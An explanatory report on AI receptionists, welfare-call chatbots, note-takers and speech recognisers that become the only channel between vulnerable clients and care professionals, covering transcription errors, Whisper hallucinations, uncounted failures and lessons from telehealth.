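# When an AI system becomes the only channel between a professional and a vulnerable client

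## How an AI system comes to stand between a client and a professional

Health and care services now use AI systems to answer telephones, make welfare calls, write up visits, interpret consultations and monitor people in their rooms. Each system passes on a version of what a patient or service user says or does to the professional responsible for their care. Usually the professional also sees or speaks to the patient, and the system mostly saves time. In some services, though, the system's version is almost all the professional gets. Its mistakes are then hard to spot, because the professional didn't hear what the patient said and the patient never sees what the system recorded.

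South Korea's welfare calls show how an AI system can come to stand between a client and a professional. Talking Buddy, an AI chatbot from the company Naver Cloud, phones older people who live alone to check on them. When it called Chung Yun-hee, who is 77, in late 2024, she was vomiting and managed only a few words before hanging up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026).

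AI care-call services typically phone clients once a week, and the calls last two to five minutes. The Asia Business Daily's *Sejong Telecom Signs Business Agreement with Naver Cloud for Clova Care Call Service* describes how a report goes to the official in charge after each call, and how the official can look the client up on a web page. If a client has no visitors, the care worker gets a record of only about five minutes of her week. If she says she is eating, the report will show that, but it won't show that her clothes have started to hang loose.

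### Who is at each end

The *client* is the patient, service user or relative who receives the care, and the *professional* is the clinician, social worker or care worker who has a duty towards them. An *intermediary* is any person or system that receives one party's message and passes a version of it to the other, such as an interpreter or a daughter who rings the doctor for her mother. An intermediary becomes the *only channel* when all or nearly all of what the professional learns about the client passes through it.

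A *vulnerable client* is someone who has difficulty noticing, correcting or getting round a communication failure because of illness, disability, age, language, isolation or dependence. People and machines both mishear callers sometimes. A confident caller who hears the wrong date read back can object and, if that fails, drive to the surgery. Someone with dementia may not remember what she said and so not notice that the record is wrong. Someone with stroke-impaired speech, like a South Yorkshire patient in The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, has to correct the system using the same speech it failed to recognise.

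The way around an AI system is often online, so it is least useful to the people who most need it. At some GP (family doctor) surgeries with an AI receptionist, patients can ask for their calls to go straight to a person, but only by email or online form, according to *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patient watchdog, Healthwatch Doncaster. Nearly 8 million people in the UK say they lack the skills to use online services fully, and older and disabled people are over-represented among them, according to *It shouldn't be this hard* (2026), a joint report by the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, and the Patients Association, a charity.

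Healthwatch Rotherham's feedback sheet, *You said, we did* (2026), includes a complaint from the son or daughter of an elderly woman that an AI receptionist shut her out when she didn't know how to use it. The same problem would probably go unrecorded for a client with nobody to complain on her behalf.

### The path of a message

A message from client to professional goes through five stages:

1. The client says or shows something.
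2. The system captures it as sound, text or a sensor reading.
3. The system condenses what it captured.
4. The system passes the result on, or stores it without notifying anyone.
5. The professional reads what arrives.

One of Talking Buddy's calls shows most of the path. An older client mentioned discomfort from a fractured rib, and the social worker's screen showed a red alert, "pain around the chest". The alert was accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only that might well suspect a heart problem. In this service, an alert prompts the social worker to review the transcript and audio file and then call the client, so the social worker learns about the rib. Where nobody opens the transcript, the third stage changes the complaint that reaches the professional.

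Three terms describe what can go wrong. An *omission* is something the client said or showed that does not reach the professional. An *insertion* is something the professional receives that the client never said or showed. *Lost signal* is a broader term for any information about the client's state that never reaches the professional, whether or not anyone put it into words. The loose clothes are a lost signal. The fourth stage depends largely on the *alert threshold*, the level of concern at which the system notifies a person.

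Some AI systems translate messages as well as relay them, so neither the client nor the professional could check the other's version even with the full transcript. Other systems reply in a person's place. An answer that a relative, a helper or an AI system gives for the client is a *proxy answer*. A system can also stand in for someone speaking to the client. A South Korean app imitates the voices of family members for people with dementia, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*.

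### Where services use these systems

The best-known AI receptionist in British general practice is Emma, from the company QuantumLoopAI. Emma picks up at once, asks callers why they are ringing and turns their answers into a written request, which a member of staff then reads. QuantumLoopAI puts the number of patients at over 2 million across hundreds of surgeries, while NDTV reported around one million.

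In the United States, the AI agents in Amazon's Connect Health can now handle a patient's whole call by themselves. They can, for instance, book an appointment and request a repeat prescription in one conversation, as Kayser reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026). The agents transfer urgent or frustrated callers to staff. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used Connect Health since June to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week.

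Welfare calls have spread furthest in South Korea. Naver's CLOVA CareCall had reached 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts by August 2024. It had 30,000 users, double the number a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. Madrid has piloted its own system with more than 5,000 calls to people over 75 who live alone, and a Finnish company is testing another, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026).

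AI note-takers listen to a visit or consultation and draft the record. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found 85 local authorities using them in social care, and 98% of GPs have access to one through the Accurx software platform, according to the charity CARE. GPs with access may not use it. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* covers all kinds of AI, including note-takers.

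Interpreting tools are at an earlier stage. The fire service in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, has completed a project on AI interpreting for foreigners who report emergencies, according to Smart City Korea (2026). Emma supports 17 languages, according to its developer, but nobody at one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to knew of anyone who had used the function.

Room monitoring ranges from trials to city programmes. A six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur will put radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes to detect falls and unusual inactivity, according to AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026). Busan is expanding a sensor scheme to 750 single-person households (Busan Metropolitan City, 2026). Talking companions are also in use, including around 14,500 Hyodol dolls in South Korea, according to the maker's figures reported by Inquirer.

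### How other contact falls away

Almost nobody sets out to make an AI system the only channel. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) advises that an AI receptionist should complement existing ways of reaching a practice, and that other routes should stay open for vulnerable groups. Human contact tends to disappear through a series of smaller decisions, each of which seems sensible to the person making it.

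Healthwatch Doncaster followed one such series closely. A surgery was losing reception staff faster than it could replace them, so it brought in Emma. Patients who couldn't use Emma came to the building before it opened at eight. Callers who were still answering Emma's questions found that the people at the door had taken the same-day appointments, and they complained of queue-jumping. Aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. To be fair to the callers, the surgery stopped same-day bookings at the desk. That closed a working *second route*, a way for client and professional to reach each other without the intermediary. The surgery has since turned Emma off, and it still can't keep its staff.

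Staffing problems are behind most of these cases. A West London practice that took 350 to 400 calls a day lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July, as Cellan-Jones recounts in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* With Emma in place, the remaining staff started the day by reading an inbox of transcripts. Cellan-Jones watched a senior receptionist read one from a man in his late 70s, decide that he needed an appointment fairly soon, and ring him to arrange it. He did speak to a person, but only after the receptionist had judged the urgency from the transcript. This practice also decided to drop Emma. Two of the surgeries Healthwatch Doncaster questioned had cut no reception posts, which suggests that managers were not simply sacking receptionists to pay for software.

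Welfare calls are automated because of a similar shortage, and the scale makes it harder to return to human callers. *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス*, a supplier's entry on a Japanese Cabinet Secretariat site, gives figures for AI calls in the city of Izumo, where the staff needed to telephone 10,000 older people fall from 100 to 5. Each worker then has 2,000 clients instead of 100, too many to telephone if the system failed. *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes the Izumo service as replacing repetitive tasks that welfare staff used to do, some of which were presumably conversations.

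It is less clear how much human contact has been lost. Naver's *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), a study of CareCall's social value by researchers at Yonsei University, reports that the system has largely automated the regular calls officials used to make to their clients. It counts reductions in phone hours and home visits as savings, but these are small. The phone time saved is valued at about 15.5 million won, which at the study's hourly rate is some 870 hours across all the agencies that replied, and some of the results for phone and visiting time were negative. Together, phone and visiting hours make up about 0.2% of the total value the study claims. On these figures, Korean officials have not withdrawn from their clients on any large scale, despite what sales material in other countries promises.

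In English general practice, the move away from face-to-face appointments began without AI. A third of GP appointments took place by phone or online in June 2025, up from 28.3% two years earlier, as Geissler reported in *Patients 'fobbed off' with remote GP appointments* (2025). Millions more people contacted their practice online in February 2026 than a year earlier, according to NHS England's *Record GP access figures* (2026). Many of those patients prefer remote contact. But when such a practice starts using an AI receptionist, fewer chances remain for someone to notice what it missed.

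Another factor is what services count. The West London practice was under government pressure to answer calls within ten minutes, and an AI receptionist meets such a target because it answers everyone at once. NHS England's official statistics, *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, January 2026* (2026), put calls that end in the automated menu in the same "dealt with" group as calls that a person answers. NHS North East London warns that a practice can lose sight of its call volumes once a separate supplier handles them, so an AI receptionist may not appear in those statistics at all. Similarly, the Naver study scales up its estimate of social value, from 14.4 billion won to about 34 billion, by the number of calls that clients answered, whatever came of them.

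Counts like these hide *silent failures*, which the system's records show as normal service. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain who gave up on Emma and hung up, but the surgery's figures showed an answered call. A manager who looks only at such figures could reasonably think the other routes are no longer needed.

### Exclusivity is a matter of degree

The same system can be the only channel for one client and a convenience for another, depending on who else visits them. Whether it is the only channel can also depend on the time of day. From December 2025 to March 2026, Nara, in Japan, ran an advice service in which an AI system answered round the clock and professionals answered from nine to five. For the other sixteen hours, users could reach only the AI system. Nara City's *高齢者を対象としたAI相談事業 実証実験報告* (2026) records 458 registered users and 3,581 messages. Busan pairs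 its sensors with a weekly call from a welfare professional, so clients hear from a person each week even if the sensors raise no alert.

Whether an AI note-taker is the channel between client and professional also depends on who reads the note. A social worker who made the visit can check an AI-drafted note against memory, but a colleague who picks up the case three months later has only the note. The note-taker has become the channel for that colleague, although nobody would have described it that way at the time of the visit.

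An AI system can be the only channel between a client and a professional even if the client never responds to it. Choi, Khor and colleagues found in *Who is left behind?* that 11.2% of 2,990 people who had agreed to CareCall's calls never answered one.

### What services hope to gain, and how good the evidence is

Services mostly want AI systems so that they can reach more people. ICT&health calculates that calling every Dutch resident over 65 for five minutes a day would take roughly 63,000 full-time workers, which no country has to spare. Surgeries want to end the eight o'clock rush of calls. Hospitals want fewer callers to give up, and Amazon reports that call abandonment at UC San Diego Health fell by 30% with its system. It is disputed whether these systems save money. QuantumLoopAI advertises cuts of up to 80% in call-handling costs, but one practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster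 that she would rather have the full-time member of staff that the system's price would pay for.

The largest hope for regular calls is that they catch trouble early. In the Naver study, about 11 billion won of the 14.4 billion won estimate comes from preventing suicides and lonely deaths. The researchers took the number of cases in which agencies said a call had revealed a risk, multiplied it by the cost of a death, and credited the calls with the full amount. This method counts every detected risk as a life saved. The researchers also found that lonely deaths rose 44.2% less where the service operated, but they compared only two provinces with the service and two without. Chung's hernia is good evidence that such a call can save someone, but the study doesn't show how often this happens.

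There is little direct evidence on AI as the only channel between a professional and a client. Watchdogs, journalists and a few research teams have gathered direct evidence of how AI receptionists, welfare calls and note-takers handle people's words, but hardly any of it separates clients who had no other contact from clients who had plenty.

For the rest, we have to argue by analogy from telehealth, human interpreting and older kinds of remote monitoring, and some of these analogies fit better than others. A doctor on a video call still hears the patient, so telehealth research probably understates what a written AI summary can lose. A human interpreter who is puzzled can stop and ask, whereas Emma, the AI system at the West London practice, recorded "I want medication" without asking which medication the patient meant.

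## Getting the client's words into the system

The West London patient who wanted medication was fairly lucky, because Emma had recorded the words correctly and the staff only had to ring back and ask what was missing. Cellan-Jones reports that the same system wrote down a patient called Peter as "Pizza", which was also harmless because nobody would believe it. A mistake becomes a problem when it looks like something a patient might really have said.

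### From sound to stored text

The system captures the client's words in four steps. A telephone, smart speaker or microphone picks up the client's voice, along with the television and anyone else in the room. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into words. A script or a language model then chooses the next question, and the system stores some version of the exchange as text.

Speech recognition software traditionally used an acoustic model to propose words that fitted the sounds and a language model to pick the most likely sequence. Newer software such as OpenAI's Whisper goes from audio to text in a single neural network. Both designs favour things people commonly say, which helps them transcribe a mumbled ordinary sentence but makes mistakes more likely when the sentence is unusual. Drug names are a weak point. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence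 Speech Recognition*, a review, covers research in which recognisers almost never got the heart medicine metoprolol succinate right.

At the West London practice, Emma followed a script from the online consultation form and asked every caller the same questions. CareCall uses a language model that generates questions during the conversation. Since August 2022 it has also been able to recall earlier calls, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. A system like this can follow up a complaint, but only if the speech recogniser has picked it up. If the recogniser transcribes "chest" as "just", the language model receives no mention of chest pain to ask about. A human receptionist has more information to work with. Sachin Jain, who runs the American insurer Scan Health Plan, told KFF Health News that in a small practice the receptionist may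 recognise a caller, notice small signs of trouble and tell the doctor.

### What an error rate measures

Developers usually judge a recogniser by its *word error rate*. They compare its transcript with a careful human one and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words the person actually spoke (N):

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

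*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and a transcript that reads "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The rate would also be 20% if the transcript read "there is some extra bleed", but no doctor would be misled. In a conversation of 1,200 words, the wrong "isn't" would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate.

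Ellis and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Ufonia, tested how well the word error rate tracks clinical harm. They used 21 real calls in which Ufonia's AI agent, Dora, checked on patients after cataract surgery, and 21 mock GP consultations. Two clinicians compared 298 mistranscribed remarks with the correct versions. For each one, they judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient if they had only the transcript, as a professional does when the system is the only channel. Most errors made no difference, but some were serious, and neither the word error rate nor any other standard score identified those well.

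The researchers also tuned a language model to make the same judgement, and it matched the clinicians' agreed verdict 90% of the time. It can't check transcripts during a live call, though, because it needs a correct transcript to compare them with, and the service wouldn't have one.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

For *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded home nursing visits in New York and ran the patients' speech through four speech recognition systems. The most accurate, Amazon's general-purpose system, had a median error rate of 39%. The rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. All four systems made more errors for Black patients. The researchers mainly blame training recordings that include too few speakers of African American English.

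These figures come from the speech of five Black and five White patients, so one or two who were hard to understand could have changed the results a lot. The test conditions also favored the software, because the patients wore microphones on their clothes, the researchers picked recordings with little background noise, and every patient was well enough to give consent unaided. The software would probably do worse with a confused woman speaking on an old telephone with the television on.

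Some of the 39% is less serious than the rest, because every missing "um" counts as an error. Commercial transcription services, which tend to leave out such words, scored 14% by the same measure. But hesitation and repetition can be signs of cognitive decline. A nurse in the room would hear them, but a professional who gets only a tidied transcript can't know they were there.

Speech recognisers have improved since 2024, and the racial gap may have narrowed, but few people seem to have checked. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), which discusses AI note-takers for nurses, criticises studies of these tools for mentioning accent and dialect as a caveat without measuring their effect. It also notes that the largest gaps in the New York study were in emotional and social language, which nurses particularly need to hear.

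The other large gap is for people with impaired speech. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper's error rate was 38.4% for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, and 25.0% for healthy older people. A second recogniser did better for both groups, but its error rate was still twice as high for people with aphasia (24.5% against 12.0%). Whisper's error rate also varied widely between individuals with aphasia, from 5.1% for one person to 102% for another (inserted words can push the rate above 100%). The worst scores came from stretches of speech that the software treated as silence and from long passages that it made up.

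*WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper returned nothing when people with dementia spoke quietly and invented text when it couldn't recognize what they said. The 25% error rate for healthy older people is high, but the effect of age alone is harder to isolate because the study had no younger group for comparison.

Speech recognisers handle very short answers badly for almost all speakers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that Google's and Amazon's recognisers deleted or garbled "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time. This hardly matters in casual chat, but if a client answers "Are you in pain?" with "mm-hm", the system can lose the entire answer.

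### Words that nobody spoke

Invented words are harder to spot than a missing answer because they leave no gap for a careful reader to notice. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions, or about one clip in 260, as harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia tend to do.

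*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a partial fix, a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The original is still widely used and has done worse in later tests. In a 2025 result quoted in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Developers have also trained newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which could spread its faults, though at least one of these recognisers, Distil-Whisper, seems to invent less than the original.

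*Calm-Whisper* (2025) treats invented text in recordings of speech as a minor problem because reviewers can usually recognise it and filter it out. That is fair when the reviewer has the audio or was in the room, or when the text is something like the applause markers and animal sounds that Whisper sometimes produces from noise. But Whisper often fills a silence with an acknowledgement. If a client on a welfare call doesn't answer when asked whether she has eaten, an invented "okay" could pass for a reply.

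These results apply to Whisper. Other recognisers, such as the Google one used for the Dora calls, may behave differently. A caller cannot tell which one a service uses.

### Emma in South Yorkshire

The local watchdogs in South Yorkshire have compiled the fullest account of how speech recognition failures affect patients in a working service. The most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster was that Emma couldn't recognise the local accent. One patient couldn't get her answers across in four separate calls. When Emma can't recognise a word, it asks the caller to spell it, and may then ask for the spelling again in the phonetic alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). This is reasonable because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But most people can't spell their medication, and Emma is most likely to ask for spellings from callers with strong accents or names uncommon in English.

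Kym Gleeson, the manager of Healthwatch Rotherham, said that accents vary a good deal even within South Yorkshire (Landymore, 2026, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*). One patient told her organisation that they had hung up and not bothered to book an appointment.

The stroke had left the woman's speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the phone with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but Emma asked her not to use it. The request presumably makes sense for most callers, whose speech is clearer close to the microphone. She tried several times to book, then gave up and moved to another practice. Her old surgery no longer uses Emma, according to The Next Web.

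The patient in serious pain whose call counted as answered had already tried an app, but the slot it offered was seven days off. Her problem needed attention the same day, and she phoned the surgery instead. Emma couldn't understand her and kept repeating itself, and the patient ended up in tears. When she explained her symptoms, she was told to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up. The advice may have been right, but staff had no reason to find out whether she went.

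A surgery has few ways to find out about a failure like this. Patients who leave, as the stroke patient did, don't appear in the complaints figures. Surgeries could count the callers who give up, but Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no surgeries do.

Some surgeries have nevertheless done well with these systems. The first to tell the watchdog about its plans wanted a system because, whenever it surveyed its patients, their top complaint was that they couldn't get through on the phone. It still uses the system, which is going well. A surgery in Barnsley has used one for longer than any other the watchdog found. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at first, and the practice manager was keen to stop, but six months in she said she would do it again. A Sheffield surgery switched its system off because it didn't work for patients, as did the short-staffed surgery where callers and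 people at the door had fought over appointments.

Healthwatch Doncaster attributes the difference largely to staff work. At the successful surgeries, someone reads what the system produces, reports the mistakes and checks that the supplier has corrected them, which is realistically a full-time job. This explanation is plausible, but Healthwatch's report describes only a few surgeries individually and gives no error rates for them, so differences between their patient populations might matter as much.

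Many patients, especially younger ones, prefer the AI system to what it replaced. They can say what they need without queuing, and somebody gets back to them. One woman who works with the watchdog would rather not talk to anybody, and she is content to wait because she knows a real person will see her request.

QuantumLoopAI disputes the criticism. According to The Next Web, the company says that it trained Emma on many accents and dialects, that callers can always ask for a human, and that over 90% of patients say things have improved. However, each surgery can set how many times a caller has to ask for a human, and a survey of Emma's users could easily miss people who hung up or changed practice. The watchdog acknowledges in its report that its own evidence leans the other way, because people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. Neither source shows what share of calls fail.

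Human receptionists fail callers too. Stamma, a charity for people who stammer, published the account of a caller who heard laughter at the other end, hung up and put off seeking care for two weeks while their health got worse. Based on Stamma's 2023 poll, about 75 adult patients at an average GP surgery stammer. For some of them, an AI system might be an improvement because it wouldn't laugh at them, provided it can wait for them to finish a word.

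### Short answers on welfare calls

On a welfare call, the care worker may learn very little even if the speech recogniser gets every word right. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of calls made by two public services in Seoul in 2024. One service used a language model that could hold an open conversation, and the other followed a fixed script. The researchers divided the clients into a talkative group and a quiet group by the length of their answers, measured in *eojeol*, the units between spaces in written Korean, which are roughly words.

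The talkative clients averaged 1.36 words per turn and the quiet ones 0.50. The researchers sorted clients by how much they said, so this gap is expected. But even after adjusting for the amount of text, words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as common among the talkative clients. Polite thanks were about equally common in both groups.

A care worker who reads "I'm fine, thank you" learns very little from it, because talkative clients routinely thanked the system and also described severe loneliness or chronic pain. The quiet clients may have had the same troubles and not mentioned them, or people with more pain may have more to talk about. The software may also account for some of the quiet. If 0.50 is a plain average, at least half of the quiet group's turns contained no recorded word, and the transcript can't show whether the client was silent or the recogniser dropped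 an "mm-hm".

Women, older people and clients of the language-model service were more likely to be in the talkative group. Only that group's answers grew longer over repeated calls. Yesil concludes that rigid scripts suppress signs of distress, but the study can't show this, because clients weren't assigned to the services at random and the two services may have had different kinds of clients. The ISRCTN trial registry entry *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* describes a randomised trial in four Korean welfare centres, but that trial won't resolve the question either, because it compares language-model calls with usual care and has no scripted calls. Open questions still seem the better choice, since a fixed script can't follow up an answer that its writer didn't expect.

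A client's words can reach the system only if the client answers the call. Choi and colleagues studied who answered among the 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural part of South Korea, who had agreed to take CareCall's calls. Each person received 12 or 13 calls over three months. The people who never answered were more likely to have low incomes, to have difficulty with everyday activities, or to live with others. People who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression answered more of their calls, and smartphone owners answered fewer. These results are encouraging for a service aimed at lonely people but discouraging for one that hopes to reach the poorest and most disabled.

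In *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, Khor and Choi sorted 2,727 CareCall users in the same area by how they behaved on the phone. The largest group, at 24%, answered reliably but said little. Another 9% rarely responded, and only 16% spoke at any length and with much expression. The more engaged users tended to be more independent and were more likely to own a smartphone. Together, the two studies suggest that the people who answer most dependably may be among those who say least.

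Those people look like successes in figures that count completed calls. Some systems record even less. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* describes a six-month Korean programme in which smart speakers asked older people a few simple questions each day and logged only whether they had responded. By default, the system flagged a case for review after three days without a response. A client who mumbled a reply every day would presumably never be flagged, even if she sounded very ill.

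A few of the right words can be enough to get a client help. In 2023 a man in the Yangcheon district of Seoul said during an automated weekly call, "I want to have surgery." District officials received the message, and a nurse visited him. He had no family, so the city's emergency welfare scheme paid for the operation, Asia Business Daily reported. This outcome depended on his knowing what he needed and being willing to say it to a machine.

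### What people tell a machine

Some evidence suggests that people will tell an AI system things they find hard to say to a person. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* describes a chatbot for people considering or taking PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. Users exchanged more than 50,000 messages with it and raised subjects such as unprotected sex, new symptoms of infection and sexual assault. In 15 cases the chatbot detected signs of severe distress, such as suicidal thoughts, and passed the conversation to a member of the care team. In another study, *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, 27 of 29 caregivers felt comfortable being interviewed by an AI system.

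Neither result shows that people disclose *more* to a machine, because neither compares what people told the machine with what they would have told a human. The caregivers also had researchers in the room, and some said this was part of why they felt at ease. PrEP users typing about their sex lives are also in a very different situation from an 85-year-old widow talking on the telephone.

The case for machines is perhaps stronger where the alternative is a relative. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that when a patient speaks little English, a family member often phones for them, and may be the last person the patient wants to tell. An AI system that spoke the patient's language could spare them from having to tell a relative.

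The evidence that people hold back is anecdotal. In a post on the feedback site Care Opinion (*Ask First app makes it impossible to get an…*), one patient refused to let private information go through a surgery's automated platform and wanted a service run by the NHS. The receptionist eventually told this patient to get past the app's questions by choosing "urgent issue", then "ongoing issue", then "other". Anyone who later read those answers would not have learned much about the patient. Several older people told Healthwatch Doncaster that they were frightened of saying the wrong thing to Emma and being cut off, and people with that fear are unlikely to volunteer an embarrassing symptom.

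What clients disclose probably depends a lot on who they think is listening. The woman who was happy to leave her request with Emma trusted the person who would read it. An older man who fears that the council will move him into a home has good reason to tell its welfare line that he is managing. He might say the same to a visiting social worker, but she would see the state of his kitchen. Researchers can find what the software missed by checking a transcript against a recording, but they can't find what the caller chose not to say this way.

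## What is lost when nobody sees the client: evidence from telehealth

For *Making home visits* (2016), Ferguson accompanied 24 social workers in two English local authorities as they worked with families where there were concerns about a child's safety. On 40 of the 71 home visits, they went upstairs to inspect the bedrooms.

On one visit, the social worker noticed a foul smell, a sticky carpet and drawn curtains on a hot, sunny day. Upstairs, something more solid than a door blocked off the third bedroom, and the mother made it clear that nobody would look inside. The social worker at least knew there was a room she hadn't seen. In another house, the father went first into the room where the baby slept and blocked the social worker at the doorway. He never objected aloud, so a transcript would probably make him look cooperative.

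Visits can go wrong too. One social worker felt so uncomfortable in a dirty house that she failed to challenge the father about neglect. She came out saying that she didn't believe half of what she had heard and would have to go back.

### Signals that aren't words

Telehealth (care by telephone, video or online message) removes only some of these signals. The table's entries for typed messages and AI summaries are inferences from how those channels work.

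| Signal | In person | Video | Telephone | Typed message | AI summary of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Seen and heard | Often visible | Sometimes audible | Lost | Usually lost |
| Skin colour | Seen | Unreliable | Lost | Lost without a photo | Lost |
| Gait | Seen | Usually out of shot | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Smell | Noticed | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| State of the home | Seen on a home visit | Partly visible | Background noise only | Lost | Lost |
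| Who else is there | Usually known | Only people in shot | Only people who make a noise | Lost | Usually lost |
| Hesitation and tone | Heard | Heard | Heard | Mostly lost | Usually lost |

The client can still describe any of these, but only if they notice it and think it worth mentioning. In *Challenges of safeguarding via remote consulting during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Dixon, Frost and colleagues, 2022), one GP pointed out that patients don't ring up to report palmar erythema, a reddening of the palms that can be a sign of liver disease.

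### Illnesses missed over the telephone

*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95 safety incidents involving remote care in the UK. Of these, 69 were complaints to NHS England, and the rest came from closed legal claims, the Welsh NHS 111 advice line and an official investigation of telephone advice about COVID-19. Almost all the incidents involved telephone calls. The researchers altered ages, sexes and clinical details in the published cases.

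In some cases, the caller's own description misled staff. A pregnant woman whose waters had broken early thought she was leaking urine, so the call handler followed a script for urinary problems. The clinician who took over accepted the history they were given, and the baby missed the chance of early steroid treatment. A 73-year-old woman with diabetes rang about throat pain and tiredness, and the surgery diagnosed a virus. She died at home a few days later, and the post-mortem found she had had a heart attack.

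Patients also misjudged how urgent their problem was. Staff asked a man with chronic lung disease and worsening breathlessness whether it was an emergency, and he said no. They booked him in for two weeks later, and he died before the appointment.

More calls didn't necessarily help, because clinicians tended to keep their first diagnosis. One woman's GP diagnosed chronic lung disease and kept monitoring her by telephone even after inhalers and antibiotics failed, until she called an ambulance and the hospital found heart failure. In another case, parents reported several times that their baby turned a funny colour when feeding. They sent photographs, but the baby had dark skin and the clinician couldn't easily see the blueness that pointed to a serious heart defect.

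Interviewees also described older patients whose new frailty or dementia went unnoticed over the telephone. This is worrying for welfare calls, since a client could give the same short, cheerful answer every week while she gradually lost the ability to cook.

Payne and colleagues stress that deaths and serious harm were extremely rare, and they found fewer than 100 cases despite an extensive search going back several years. This is only partly reassuring. Most of the cases came to light because somebody complained or made a claim, and a client with no relatives is less likely to have anyone to do that. The study can't give a rate of harm, and it can't prove that the telephone caused the harm, because doctors miss heart attacks in person too.

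The same team followed 12 GP practices for about two years to learn why things don't go wrong more often, and found that much of the reason was that staff acted on doubts. A man with diabetes rang to ask for painkillers for his sinuses after waking in the night with pain and vomiting. His story didn't quite make sense and he "sounded unwell", so the trainee GP persuaded him to come in. When the GP went to fetch him, he was lying down in the waiting room, and he was having a heart attack. An accurate summary of his call would have said that he had sinus pain and vomiting and wanted painkillers.

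Some services had turned such experience into rules. Out-of-hours doctors would see a child in person if the parent rang back, and they wouldn't assess abdominal pain remotely. One nurse made unannounced home visits to patients who had no telephone. In another practice, a receptionist found a mention of suicidal feelings in a routine request for a sick note and moved the request to the urgent list. Software could probably have caught the mention, because the patient had written it down.

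### When a good voice is a bad sign

Even a sign that clinicians can hear over the telephone can mislead them. *Safety implications of remote assessments for suspected COVID-19* (Wieringa, Neves and colleagues, 2022) draws on the accounts of 87 patients, clinicians and others from the first wave of the pandemic. Call handlers and clinicians told some patients that they weren't ill enough to need medical attention if they could talk in complete sentences. But some people with COVID-19 had dangerously low oxygen without feeling breathless. Clinicians learned that severe breathlessness was a useful sign when they heard it but that its absence meant little.

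Some clinicians found it more useful to ask what the patient could still do than to ask her to describe her symptoms. A patient who couldn't describe her breathing well might mention that she was struggling to get out of bed. An AI system could easily ask about this on every call and compare the answer with last week's, which an overworked doctor who had never met the patient couldn't do.

The clinicians were particularly worried about isolated patients who didn't realise how ill they were. One call handler told a single parent that somebody else would need to ring when she became really breathless. An audit of NHS 111 calls about suspected COVID-19, which Wieringa and colleagues cite, found that 60% didn't meet the criteria for a "safe" call. The audit followed staff concerns, and a new disease had overwhelmed the service, so the figure is weak evidence about telephone care in ordinary times.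 But relying on a sick person to judge her own decline is also dangerous outside a pandemic.

### Who else is in the room

Safeguarding, the British term for protecting people from abuse and neglect, depends on knowing who can hear the conversation. Dixon and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs in 2020, and one described a patient who spent ten minutes talking about a physical symptom. The GP learned the cause, severe domestic violence, only after examining her and asking how it had happened. The GP would have handled the case completely differently by telephone. The GPs also thought it virtually impossible to assess mental capacity, a patient's ability to make a particular decision, by telephone or video.

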